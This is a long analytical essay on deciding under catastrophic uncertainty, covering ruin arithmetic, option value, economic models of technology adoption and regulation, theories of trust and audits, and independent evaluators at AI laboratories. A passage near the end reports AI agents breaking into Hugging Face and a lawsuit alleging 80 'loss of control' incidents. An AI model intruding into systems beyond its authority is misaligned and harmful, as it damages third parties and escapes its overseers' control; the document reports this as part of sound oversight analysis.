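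Calling a possibility "realistic" also involves an unstated judgement about probability. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, describes this difficulty in deciding whether to protect AI systems that might be able to suffer. A precautionary rule needs a probability threshold above which protection begins, but estimates of AI consciousness are so uncertain that nobody can say with confidence whether a system is above it. A stricter rule against building any AI whose consciousness is uncertain has a similar problem, because people also disagree about which systems are uncertain cases. Vague estimates are less of a problem when they all lie well above any sensible threshold. Most published estimates of the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI do, though critics dispute whether those estimates mean anything.

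### Small chances of ruin that add up

Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle*, gave a mathematical reason for treating some dangers differently. By ruin they mean a loss from which there is no recovery. If each use of a technology has a 0.1% chance of causing ruin, the chance of at least one ruin in 1,000 uses is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A gambler whose bets make money on average can still go broke and have to stop betting. Similarly, a society that destroys itself cannot make up the loss later. Taleb and colleagues therefore reject ordinary cost-benefit analysis when the risk is ruin. They apply their precautionary principle only to harm that could spread through a whole system, such as the global environment. They think it mostly doesn't apply to nuclear power, because the damage from an accident is local.

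The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the chance of ruin stays the same with each use. If people learned enough from each use to make the next one 1% less risky, the total chance of ruin would stay below 10% however often they used the technology. The arithmetic also assumes that each use is a separate gamble. The 0.1% might instead be the chance that every use shares one hidden flaw, which would cause ruin the first time. In that case, 1,000 uses are no more dangerous than one, and a single safe use shows that the rest are safe. Real technologies lie somewhere between separate gambles and a single shared flaw.

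Doing without a technology can also involve a repeated chance of ruin. If a vaccine platform would prevent a pandemic that has a 0.1% chance each year of ending civilisation, the same formula counts against refusing the platform.

The argument is still useful. An agency that approves products one at a time, each with a risk it considers negligible, may accept a total risk that it would have refused if anyone had added it up. Setting a limit for the whole series would prevent that.

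### Genetically modified crops and Golden Rice

Taleb and colleagues applied their argument to genetically modified crops. They feared that any harm would not stay in one field, because living things reproduce and spread. Engineers can combine genes that breeding would never bring together, and farmers may then plant the resulting crops across continents without the long period of local trial and error that older crops went through.

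Two years later, the US National Academies published *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a review of about 900 studies. It found no substantiated evidence that the crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones, and no conclusive evidence that they had caused environmental problems. It also compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten these crops for two decades, with those in western Europe, where people had eaten few of them, and found no difference that suggested the crops caused disease. But it found that weeds and insects had evolved resistance in many places, and it warned that long-term environmental effects are hard to establish.

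The crops' record answers the ruin argument less fully than their supporters often assume. If growing them had a 0.1% chance of causing ruin each year, there would still be a 98% chance of 20 years without ruin. The record is good evidence against common harms, but it is too short to show whether the yearly chance of ruin is 0.1% or zero.

The review is a stronger argument against the idea that genetic engineering is especially dangerous. Conventional breeding can also cause large, unplanned genetic changes, and the committee advised regulators to examine a crop's new traits rather than the method that produced it. Planting genetically similar crops everywhere is risky whatever the method. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop because most of the country's conventionally bred hybrids shared one weakness. The loss was severe, but seed companies soon went back to resistant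 varieties. That history supports diversity and monitoring for any widely planted crop more than it supports a ban on one method of producing crops.

Caution about these crops may also have caused deaths. In 2000, scientists announced Golden Rice, which they had engineered to contain beta-carotene. The body turns beta-carotene into vitamin A, and a lack of vitamin A blinds and kills children in many poor countries. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman (2014) estimated in *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* that delaying the rice had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India since 2002.

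That figure assumes that the rice could have been in use by then. The first version contained little beta-carotene, developers did not announce a much richer one until 2005, and a variety they later field-tested had disappointing yields. *Disembedding Grain* (Stone and Glover, 2016) argues that such problems explain the delay better than activism does. Regulation and opposition still had some effect. The Philippines approved the rice for growing in 2021, and a court there revoked the permit in 2024. Caution probably led to the loss of far fewer than 1.4 million years of life, but the loss is unlikely to be zero.

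Taleb and colleagues said that citing hunger to argue for genetically modified crops is like urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. A rough calculation shows how large the risk would have to be to justify delaying Golden Rice. Eight billion people with an average of 40 years left have 320 billion years of life in total, and the estimated 1.4 million years lost in India are about four millionths of that. Even if that estimate is right, the delay was justified if it removed a chance of more than about four in a million that Golden Rice would kill everyone.

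No safety study is reliable to one part in a million, so a study alone can't show that a risk is below that threshold. But a flaw in a safety study is not a reason to expect ruin, as the pencil example showed. Golden Rice makes a pigment that people already eat in carrots, and nobody has described a plausible way for it to end the world. The ruin argument is much stronger for an engineered virus that spreads between people, because it is easy to describe how one could cause a global disaster.

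### What it is worth to wait

Irreversible harm can justify caution even when nobody expects ruin. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to build on wild land. People who preserve the land can still build on it later, but building destroys the wilderness permanently. If they expect to learn more about what the land is worth, building now should have to meet a higher standard than a comparison of expected costs and benefits, even if they don't mind risk. The higher standard accounts for option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

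For example, the agency can release a technology fully, release it in stages or hold it back. Suppose that its advisers now estimate a 50% chance of a boon, a 30% chance of a fizzle and a 20% chance of a disaster, and that a delay would reduce any later gains by 10%.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Full release now | −27 |
| Staged release now | 19.5 |
| Wait, if waiting reveals the outcome | 47.7 |
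| Wait, if waiting teaches nothing | 17.55 |

If the agency learns the outcome by waiting, it can release the technology fully if it would be a boon (worth 100) or a fizzle (worth 10), and hold it back if it would be a disaster. The expected value is then 0.9 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 10) = 47.7. If the agency learns nothing by waiting, it chooses staged release anyway and loses 10% of that option's value.

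The same delay is therefore much better than acting now if it reveals the outcome, and slightly worse if it teaches nothing. It is worthwhile when the chance of revealing the outcome is above about one in fifteen. This threshold is low because the delay loses little and a hidden flaw would do so much harm. If delay destroyed more than about 63% of the gains, even perfect information would not be worth waiting for.

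Anyone who proposes a delay should therefore be able to say what people will learn from it, how, and roughly when. The agency also has to consider whether it could learn the same thing by releasing the technology to a few people. Economists have built several models of this problem, and their advice differs mainly because they assume different things about how people learn.

### If time reveals the danger

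*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, such as widespread misuse. A disaster would do damage in every sector using the technology, and some of those sectors could not switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming.

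A sector should switch once the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss, which is

(chance that disaster strikes now) × (chance that the sector cannot switch back) × (value of the lasting loss)

The first term shrinks as years pass without damage, and the gain grows as the technology improves. Sectors where the damage would be small should therefore adopt the technology first, and dangerous ones much later. Adoption starts slowly and then usually speeds up.

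In their example, the technology initially has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and if it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years.

If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement favors slower adoption here because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Also, when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a few years of delay sacrifices few of them, while a permanent disaster could eliminate nearly all of them. This result holds only if the damage from a disaster exceeds what the technology produces. When the damage is smaller, faster improvement is a reason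 to adopt sooner.

The 40-year figure is not a forecast or a recommendation for AI. In the example, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so there is little to gain from adopting it early. If it started out 50% better, then under the same formula about an eighth of sectors would switch at once and the rest would follow over about 29 years. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people care only about average results, and that people learn about the danger over time, however few sectors use the technology. They defend the last assumption on the grounds that people can often recognise misuses before a technology is widespread.

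In this model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. They may also introduce it to sectors in the wrong order. Disinformation, for example, might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A single tax on the technology would slow adoption everywhere without correcting the order, so it can help to temporarily ban the technology in the sectors where it could do the most harm and allow it elsewhere.

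### If only use reveals the danger

In the main model of *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Joshua Gans (2024) instead assumes that people can discover harm only by using the technology. The model has two periods, and wider use in the first makes people more likely to discover any harm before the second.

Suppose that in each of two periods, full use of a technology brings a benefit of 1 but does damage of 4 if the technology is harmful, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Someone who could learn nothing from using the technology would refuse it if the chance of harm was above 25%. At 30%, using it for one period has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. But full use reveals whether the technology is harmful, so people can continue only if it isn't. The second period is then worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which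 more than makes up for the loss. If people can reverse their decision, going ahead is worthwhile until the chance of harm reaches about 39%.

This is a real argument for speed, because waiting would teach nothing in this case. However, it depends on small trials revealing little. In the model, if a technology is harmful, using it at a tenth of full scale has only a one in ten chance of revealing the harm. A trial that showed no harm would lower the chance that the technology is harmful from 30% to about 28%, which is still too high to go ahead. In other cases, a small trial can reveal nearly as much as full use at a fraction of the risk. Common side effects of a drug show up in small trials, but effects on elections or the job market may not.

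If people cannot reverse their decision, learning from use moves the best starting scale away from both extremes. With the same numbers and a 20% chance of harm, they should begin at about 69% of full scale, rather than the 100% that would be best without learning. With a 26% chance, they should begin at about 47%, rather than not at all. Gans also considers what he calls lab learning, in which people can discover the harm without using the technology.

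| How people learn | If they can reverse their decision | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt faster | Slower if optimistic, sometimes faster if pessimistic |
| In the lab | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best rate of first-period use. "Optimistic" here means expecting the benefits to exceed the harm. The disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman is therefore about facts that people can investigate separately for each danger. Gans thinks laboratory tests work better for many physical products, where the laboratory resembles the world, than for technologies such as AI in schools, where the effects depend on how people change their behaviour. His model is a poor guide to catastrophes because it assumes that society survives the harm and can use what it has learned.

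### Why a cap can work better than a tax

Regulators often know less than the companies they regulate, and may not know what those companies are likely to discover. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the rule that gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever a company learns. They assume that development is irreversible, that the company learns privately as it develops the technology, and that it would always choose at least as much development as society would.

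They propose a fixed fee to enter, no further tax on development, and a hard cap on how far development can go. Suppose again that a technology brings a benefit of 1 and may do damage of 4, but that the company would bear only half of the damage. The company will want to continue as long as it thinks the chance of harm is below 50%, while society would want to stop at 25%. Below the cap, the company is free to stop if bad news worries it enough. Society would want to stop then too, so interfering would gain nothing. But if the company's estimate is, say, 40%, it will want to continue when society would not, and the cap stops it.

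A tax that rises steadily with development could deal with this company if the regulator knew what the company would learn. Without that knowledge, the tax may fail badly, because the company may keep receiving just enough good news to make paying it worthwhile. That news may be only that no disaster has happened yet. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that there may be no limit to how bad the outcome can be for society.

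If the regulator also learns, the best rule moves the cap as the regulator's evidence changes. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, extend the idea to technologies that people learn about both by using them and by waiting. The best guarantee then comes from an adaptive speed limit, which restricts how much a company can scale up the technology in each period and changes with the evidence. A company that expects to learn something may choose to go slower than the limit. This only helps society, because the company can still decide not to build what it has put off.

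Several rules protect society against both unknown learning and unknown company motives, but the speed limit is the only one of them that a regulator would never have reason to abandon later. This matters because companies have less reason to respect a regulator's rules if they expect it to give in.

These results support capping how far a company can scale up a technology, but they don't establish how cautious the cap should be. The regulator sets the cap where it would choose to stop on its own evidence, so an optimistic regulator would set a high one. The regulator must also be able to measure how far a company has scaled up the technology, and to enforce the cap. As with maximin, a guarantee against the worst case has a drawback. If a company discovers that its technology is safe but can't convince anyone, the cap delays the benefits for everybody. A regulator with enough expertise to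 check the company's evidence could raise the cap sooner.

### Growth and lives forgone

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In his basic model, AI raises economic growth but brings a constant yearly chance of extinction, and society chooses how long to use the AI. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year with a 1% yearly chance of extinction, and people initially value a year of life at six times their yearly consumption. Society should continue until this value reaches ten times yearly consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the yearly risk.

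How long people should run AI depends on how much they value extra income once they are already rich. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to their wellbeing, they should run it for 40 years. By then they would consume about 55 times as much and would have accepted a one in three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, they should stop after about four and a half years, having accepted a risk of about 4%. Evidence about AI cannot settle which assumption is right, because that depends on what people value.

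Estimates of this kind are also easy to get wrong. Houlden extended Jones's model to calculate the optimal length of a pause. According to a correction in August 2025, an error in the code had affected the results. With the error fixed, some pause was optimal in some cases.

The case against delay is stronger when AI might save lives as well as make people richer. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is less like playing Russian roulette than like having risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. If it kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, average remaining life expectancy would rise from about 40 years to about 1,400. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy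 compared with never launching it, as long as the chance *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. That limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. Lengthening the average life also doesn't make a policy acceptable, since killing 97% of people for certain and giving the rest 1,400 years would lengthen it too.

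The case for launching soon is strongest when the alternative is never launching, but Bostrom also considers launching later. He finds that waiting is usually worthwhile when the initial risk is high and safety research is making steady progress, though in most cases for less than ten years. If the research is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little.

As a rough calculation, a constant death rate that gives people 40 more years on average is 2.5% a year. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, a year's delay then improves people's chance of reaching the longer life only if it cuts that risk to below about 18%. The actual death rate is lower because most people alive are not yet old. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.8% of the world's population. At that rate, cutting the risk to about 19.4% would be enough.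 Short delays therefore lead to fewer deaths than the constant rate suggests, but tens of millions of deaths is still an enormous loss if nobody makes AI safer during that year.

Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. He argued earlier that if future generations also count, even very long delays could be right when they reduce the risk of extinction. Someone who accepts his figures can therefore still support a long delay by giving weight to people who don't yet exist. For people alive now, he tends to favour moving quickly to very capable AI and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

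### Rivals who may go ahead anyway

Developers and governments often say that if they hold back, a less careful rival will build the technology instead. If that is true, holding back no longer has a payoff of zero. Suppose a rival might fully release a technology with the same hidden flaw as the agency's. A disaster would hurt both countries equally, but the agency's country would get none of the rival's gains. The agency still puts the chance of disaster at 20%.

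| Agency's choice | Rival stays out | Rival releases fully |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | −27 | −27 |
| Staged release | 19.5 | −48.5 |
| Holding back | 0 | −80 |

If the rival is certain to go ahead, the ranking reverses. The agency can no longer prevent the disaster, so it may as well collect the benefits if the technology turns out well. But with these numbers, full release is better than staged release only if the chance of the rival going ahead is above about 68%, so the mere possibility that it will isn't enough to justify full release.

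The calculation also assumes that the rival ignores what the agency does. Rivals often race because they are afraid of falling behind. If the agency's restraint lowered the chance of a rival release from 90% to 30%, the value of staged release would rise from about −42 to about −1, well above the −27 for full release. But a rival that gained a decisive military advantage could make holding back worse than the table shows. An official who uses the argument from rivals should therefore estimate how likely the rival is to continue if the agency holds back and if it doesn't, and give evidence for both estimates.

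*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports that Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, thinks an agreement between the United States and China not to build superintelligence is more plausible than people assume. He argues that if progress is gradual, leaders will be able to see the danger in existing systems instead of having to imagine it. His argument is a reason not to treat the rival's behaviour as fixed, though the warning might come too late, or each side might see the same systems as a reason to hurry.

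A developer with a large enough lead can delay somewhat even when it has a determined rival. Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the lead as a limited amount of time that a careful developer can spend. Gan takes his figures from the AI Futures Project, which estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. In his scenario, AI developed at full speed would go from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A delay of no more than a year could reduce that chance to 8% if the developer first puts all its computing power into safety research and then resumes development.

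These numbers are judgements, not measurements, and Li Gan's model includes the rival only as a deadline. The result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. Meeting the deadline while keeping the monthly risk under the scenario's limit requires research to be at least 57% as productive as he assumes, and the minimum may be higher.

Slowing down without doing safety research could even increase the danger. Li Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, distinguishes the risk of creating a more powerful system from the risk of having one in use. Making the same advances more slowly leaves the first risk unchanged and gives existing systems more time to do harm. A leader that stopped for a year and did no safety research would use up its lead and know little more about how to control the next system.

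## Decide whom to trust, and with what

A regulator can cap how far a company scales up a technology, but the company holds much of the evidence for where to set the cap. A company's promise to use its lead over competitors for safety research is also hard for outsiders to check, because only the company knows how it uses its computers. Anyone who sets or judges such a rule has to decide which of the company's statements to believe and which to check.

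### Why people trust when they cannot know

Nobody can list everything that might go wrong with a new technology and prepare for all of it. Luhmann argued in *Trust* (1973) that trust makes such situations manageable by reducing the possibilities a person has to consider. A minister who trusts a laboratory's safety team can stop imagining all the ways it might be careless. Distrust simplifies life too, since someone who assumes developers lie can ignore most of what they publish. But Luhmann thought distrustful people end up depending on less information and closing off more of their options.

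His theory explains why trust is attractive, but not when it is justified. A minister who trusts a careless laboratory feels the same relief.

In *The Nature of Trust*, Möllering (2001) describes trust as a mental process with three elements. The first is interpretation, which means drawing good reasons for trust from experience, such as a laboratory's past conduct. Those reasons never prove that the laboratory will behave well next time, so trust also requires suspension, which means setting aside what nobody can know and treating the matter as settled for now. Together these produce the third element, a favourable expectation. With a new technology there is little experience to interpret, so trust depends more on suspension.

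People suspend doubt about some things but not others. For *Trust in the face of uncertainty*, Frederiksen (2014) interviewed 19 people in Denmark about their friends, relatives and colleagues. He found that they mostly kept trust separate from calculating risk. One man, Carl, kept loans out of his friendships, so he never had to wonder whether a friend would pay him back. The study was small and did not cover trust in institutions. Still, an official could sensibly do something similar by accepting a developer's word about its release schedule while demanding independent evidence about dangers.

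### Trust as a bet

The sociologist James Coleman (1990), in *Foundations of Social Theory*, treated trust as a bet. In his view a person should trust someone when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *L* / *G*

where *p* is the chance that the other party proves trustworthy, *G* is the gain if they do, and *L* is the loss if they don't.

Suppose the agency from the earlier payoff table is planning a staged release, and the developer assures it that the technology has no hidden flaw. If the agency believes this and releases the technology fully, it gets 100 instead of 60 if the technology is a boon, a gain of 40. If the assurance is false, it gets −400 instead of −60, a loss of 340. The loss is 8.5 times the gain, so the agency should take the developer's word only if it is more than 89.5% confident that the assurance is true.

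That threshold depends on the payoffs the agency assumes.

| Assumption | Gain if the assurance is true | Loss if it is false | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a flaw, the technology is a boon | 40 | 340 | 89.5% |
| Without a flaw, it is a boon or a fizzle, about equally likely | About 23 | 340 | About 94% |
| As in the first row, but a boon is worth 460 after full release | 400 | 340 | 46% |
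| As in the first row, but a disaster costs 4,000 after full release | 40 | 3,940 | 99% |

The third row shows that a developer can make its safety assurance easier to accept without offering any evidence of safety, just by persuading the agency that the benefits would be enormous. An official should therefore get the estimate of benefits from someone other than whoever gives the assurance.

Coleman's rule is only as good as the estimate of *p*, and Frederiksen's interviews suggest that it's a poor description of how people trust their friends. But an agency must be able to defend the decisions it makes for strangers, and the rule shows what the agency would have to believe to justify trusting someone.

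### What an audit is worth

Suppose the agency is 80% confident in the developer's assurance, which is too low to act on. It hires an auditor who catches 80% of false assurances and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 assurances like this one, 800 would be true and pass. Of the 200 false ones, the auditor would catch 160 and miss 40. An assurance that passes is therefore true in 800 of 840 cases, or about 95%, and the agency can go ahead with full release.

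Taking the developer's word without an audit would leave the agency 36 worse off on average than staged release. Releasing fully only if the technology passes an audit would leave it about 18 better off than staged release. If the agency also holds the technology back after a failed audit, the gain rises to 28. The agency could therefore justify spending a good deal on the audit.

An auditor who catches only half of false assurances would raise the agency's confidence to about 89%, just short of the threshold. With these numbers, the auditor has to catch at least 53% to reach the threshold. An honest, competent audit can therefore fail to change the agency's decision if the developer keeps the auditor away from the places where a flaw is most likely to be.

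A second auditor who also catches 80%, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's, would raise confidence to 99%. But two auditors who rely on the same data from the developer will tend to miss the same flaws.

The word "false" here covers honest mistakes as well as lies. Luhmann cites the sociologist Bernard Barber, who distinguished expecting people to be technically competent from expecting them to put others' interests before their own. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb had no reason to mislead anyone about its yield, but their prediction was still wrong.

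### Betrayal and trustworthiness

In *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Annette Baier (1986) argued that trust is more than relying on someone, because people who trust can be betrayed. Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never accepted responsibility for telling them the time. Baier also analysed trust as a relation with three parts, in which one person trusts another with something valued and so gives them some freedom to decide how to look after it.

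Coleman's rule doesn't account for this difference, because *p* can be 90% either because a developer's managers are conscientious or because they fear a lawsuit. Confidence based on the managers' character should fall when they leave, while confidence based on their fear of lawsuits should fall when a government grants the company immunity. Luhmann notes that people may be able to rely on others' interests precisely because they are interests. An agency that knows why it expects good conduct will know which changes to watch for.

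Baier proposed a test for whether a trusting relationship is decent. Each side should be able to learn why the other relies on it without that knowledge destroying the relationship. The relationship fails the test if a company counts on the public not understanding its product, or if the public counts on the company not noticing how easily it could cheat.

In *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) thinks companies and governments should aim to be trustworthy and to give others evidence that lets them recognise it. They often say they want to "rebuild trust", but she thinks this is the wrong aim because more trust in untrustworthy people makes things worse. In later talks she suggested judging whether people are competent, honest and reliable at the particular task. She also praised institutions that make themselves vulnerable, such as a shop that promises to take goods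 back without asking why. A developer does something similar when it lets a critic publish findings that the developer cannot veto.

### What experiments have found

People seem to rely on trust most when they know least. Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, asked 91 people to rate the risks and benefits of 25 technologies and activities, their trust in the authorities in charge, and their own knowledge of each one. For hazards people knew little about, greater trust was associated with lower perceived risk and higher perceived benefit. For hazards they knew well, there was no significant relationship.

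This fits Luhmann's theory, but it does not show that trust caused the judgements. In *Trust in Risk Regulation* (2005), Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon concluded from three sets of British data that people's trust in regulators of genetically modified food reflected whether they accepted the food more than it led them to accept it. If so, a campaign to raise trust in regulators may do little to change people's minds about a technology they already dislike.

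People can also trust experts and still worry about a technology, which is reasonable under deep uncertainty because even honest experts cannot disclose effects they do not know about. *Limits of Knowledge and the Limited Importance of Trust* (Lennart Sjöberg, 2001) found that perceived risk depended more on whether people thought a technology had effects unknown to science than on whether they trusted those in charge.

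In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), Paul Slovic tested the old idea that trust is easier to lose than to win. He asked 103 students how 45 imagined news items about a nuclear power station near their homes would affect their trust in its managers. Bad news had a much greater effect than good news. The only good news with a substantial effect was that a board of local people had legal authority to close the plant.

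The students were reacting to imaginary events, so the study did not measure how trust changes in practice. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) found a similar imbalance among 396 British people asked about genetically modified food. But people with firm views mostly interpreted events to suit those views, while bad news clearly outweighed good news among people with intermediate attitudes. A scandal may therefore matter most to people who have not made up their minds.

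Losing trust quickly can also be rational. Suppose an agency thinks there is an 80% chance that a developer is reliable. A reliable developer gives a false assurance 1% of the time, and an unreliable one 20% of the time. One true assurance raises the agency's estimate to about 83%, because even unreliable developers usually tell the truth. One false assurance lowers it to about 17%, and the agency would then need 15 true assurances in a row to return to 80%.

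### When more information lowers trust

Some sociologists who build on Luhmann argue that a developer can lose trust by publishing more about its work. Each new detail draws attention to another thing that could go wrong and another decision that someone could have made differently. People also tolerate harm from their own choices better than harm from other people's, so seeing more of the developer's decisions can make them less willing to accept the results.

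This argument is mainly theoretical, and a fall in trust may be the right response. If a laboratory reports ten accidents that nobody knew about, the public should trust it less. The danger is that a more secretive laboratory with twenty accidents will look safer. Regulators can reduce that danger by requiring every developer to report the same things.

O'Neill was also sceptical of openness for its own sake, since people may be unable to judge a mass of unsorted information. They need evidence they can assess, or someone competent to assess it for them. Both are scarce for advanced AI.

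### What AI developers have asked people to believe

In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview that people should not simply trust him, and that the board's power to fire him was important. That November the board fired him, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was back, with a largely new board. The law firm WilmerHale later concluded that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety. OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report.

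Before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, outsiders could check that it had the legal power to do so, but they couldn't know whether a dismissal would last. Afterwards, they had too little information to judge whether the board had been right. Anyone who had counted on the board as a safeguard had relied on an untested one.

Public opinion of AI companies was already poor before the incidents of 2026. In Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 59% of American adults and 55% of the AI experts surveyed had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Pew conducted the surveys in 2024, so they cannot show how the later incidents affected opinion. They also measure general attitudes, and O'Neill has long argued that people keep using services they tell pollsters they do not trust.

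In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that companies then admitted to a series of similar failures. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general claimed that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is one side's accusation in a lawsuit, and outsiders could not have tested a claim of this kind from published information.

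Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why earlier outside tests gave little protection. Apollo, which tests AI systems for signs of deception, says outsiders often examined only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many dangers also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the deeper work itself, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

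### A check from inside Anthropic

An accurate public statement can still leave out a lot. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same report expressed less certainty, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

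METR examined Anthropic's data and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but that estimate was also very uncertain. In informal polls, employees had estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do.

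METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check that evidence. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose that they depended on missing material. The public therefore has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement if METR has less to gain from a particular answer.

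METR did publish one finding that Anthropic had reason to dislike. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold meant to give early warning of danger from AI that automates research. This public disagreement is some evidence of METR's independence.

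Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risk METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, though a company could use it to hide almost anything about how it builds AI. It is more convincing when an evaluator who has seen the missing evidence can say publicly whether the cuts were reasonable.

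### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company with access like that of employees, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable, but that some of what it knows would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore wants to show that information to a few outsiders who can publish their reasoning and conclusions.

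CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's staff have office space, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publicly question any cut Anthropic makes to METR's reports. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

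OpenAI announced agreements in November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory, and Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the laboratory's access is not comparable to an employee's. Three of the arrangements show how much the terms can vary under the same name.

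| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | A six-week pilot |
| What the company can remove from reports | Narrowly defined information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

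Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which supplies the computing power and equipment. But OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides on each request for further access. Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee may be able to act on evidence the public cannot see, although its members belong to the organisation under review.

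Critics think the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale. She objects that assessors have narrow assignments and cannot read employees' internal messages. Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before it can talk substantively with any employee the company has not approved in advance. Employees often know which questions an outsider has failed to ask, so these limits could cause audits to miss more problems.

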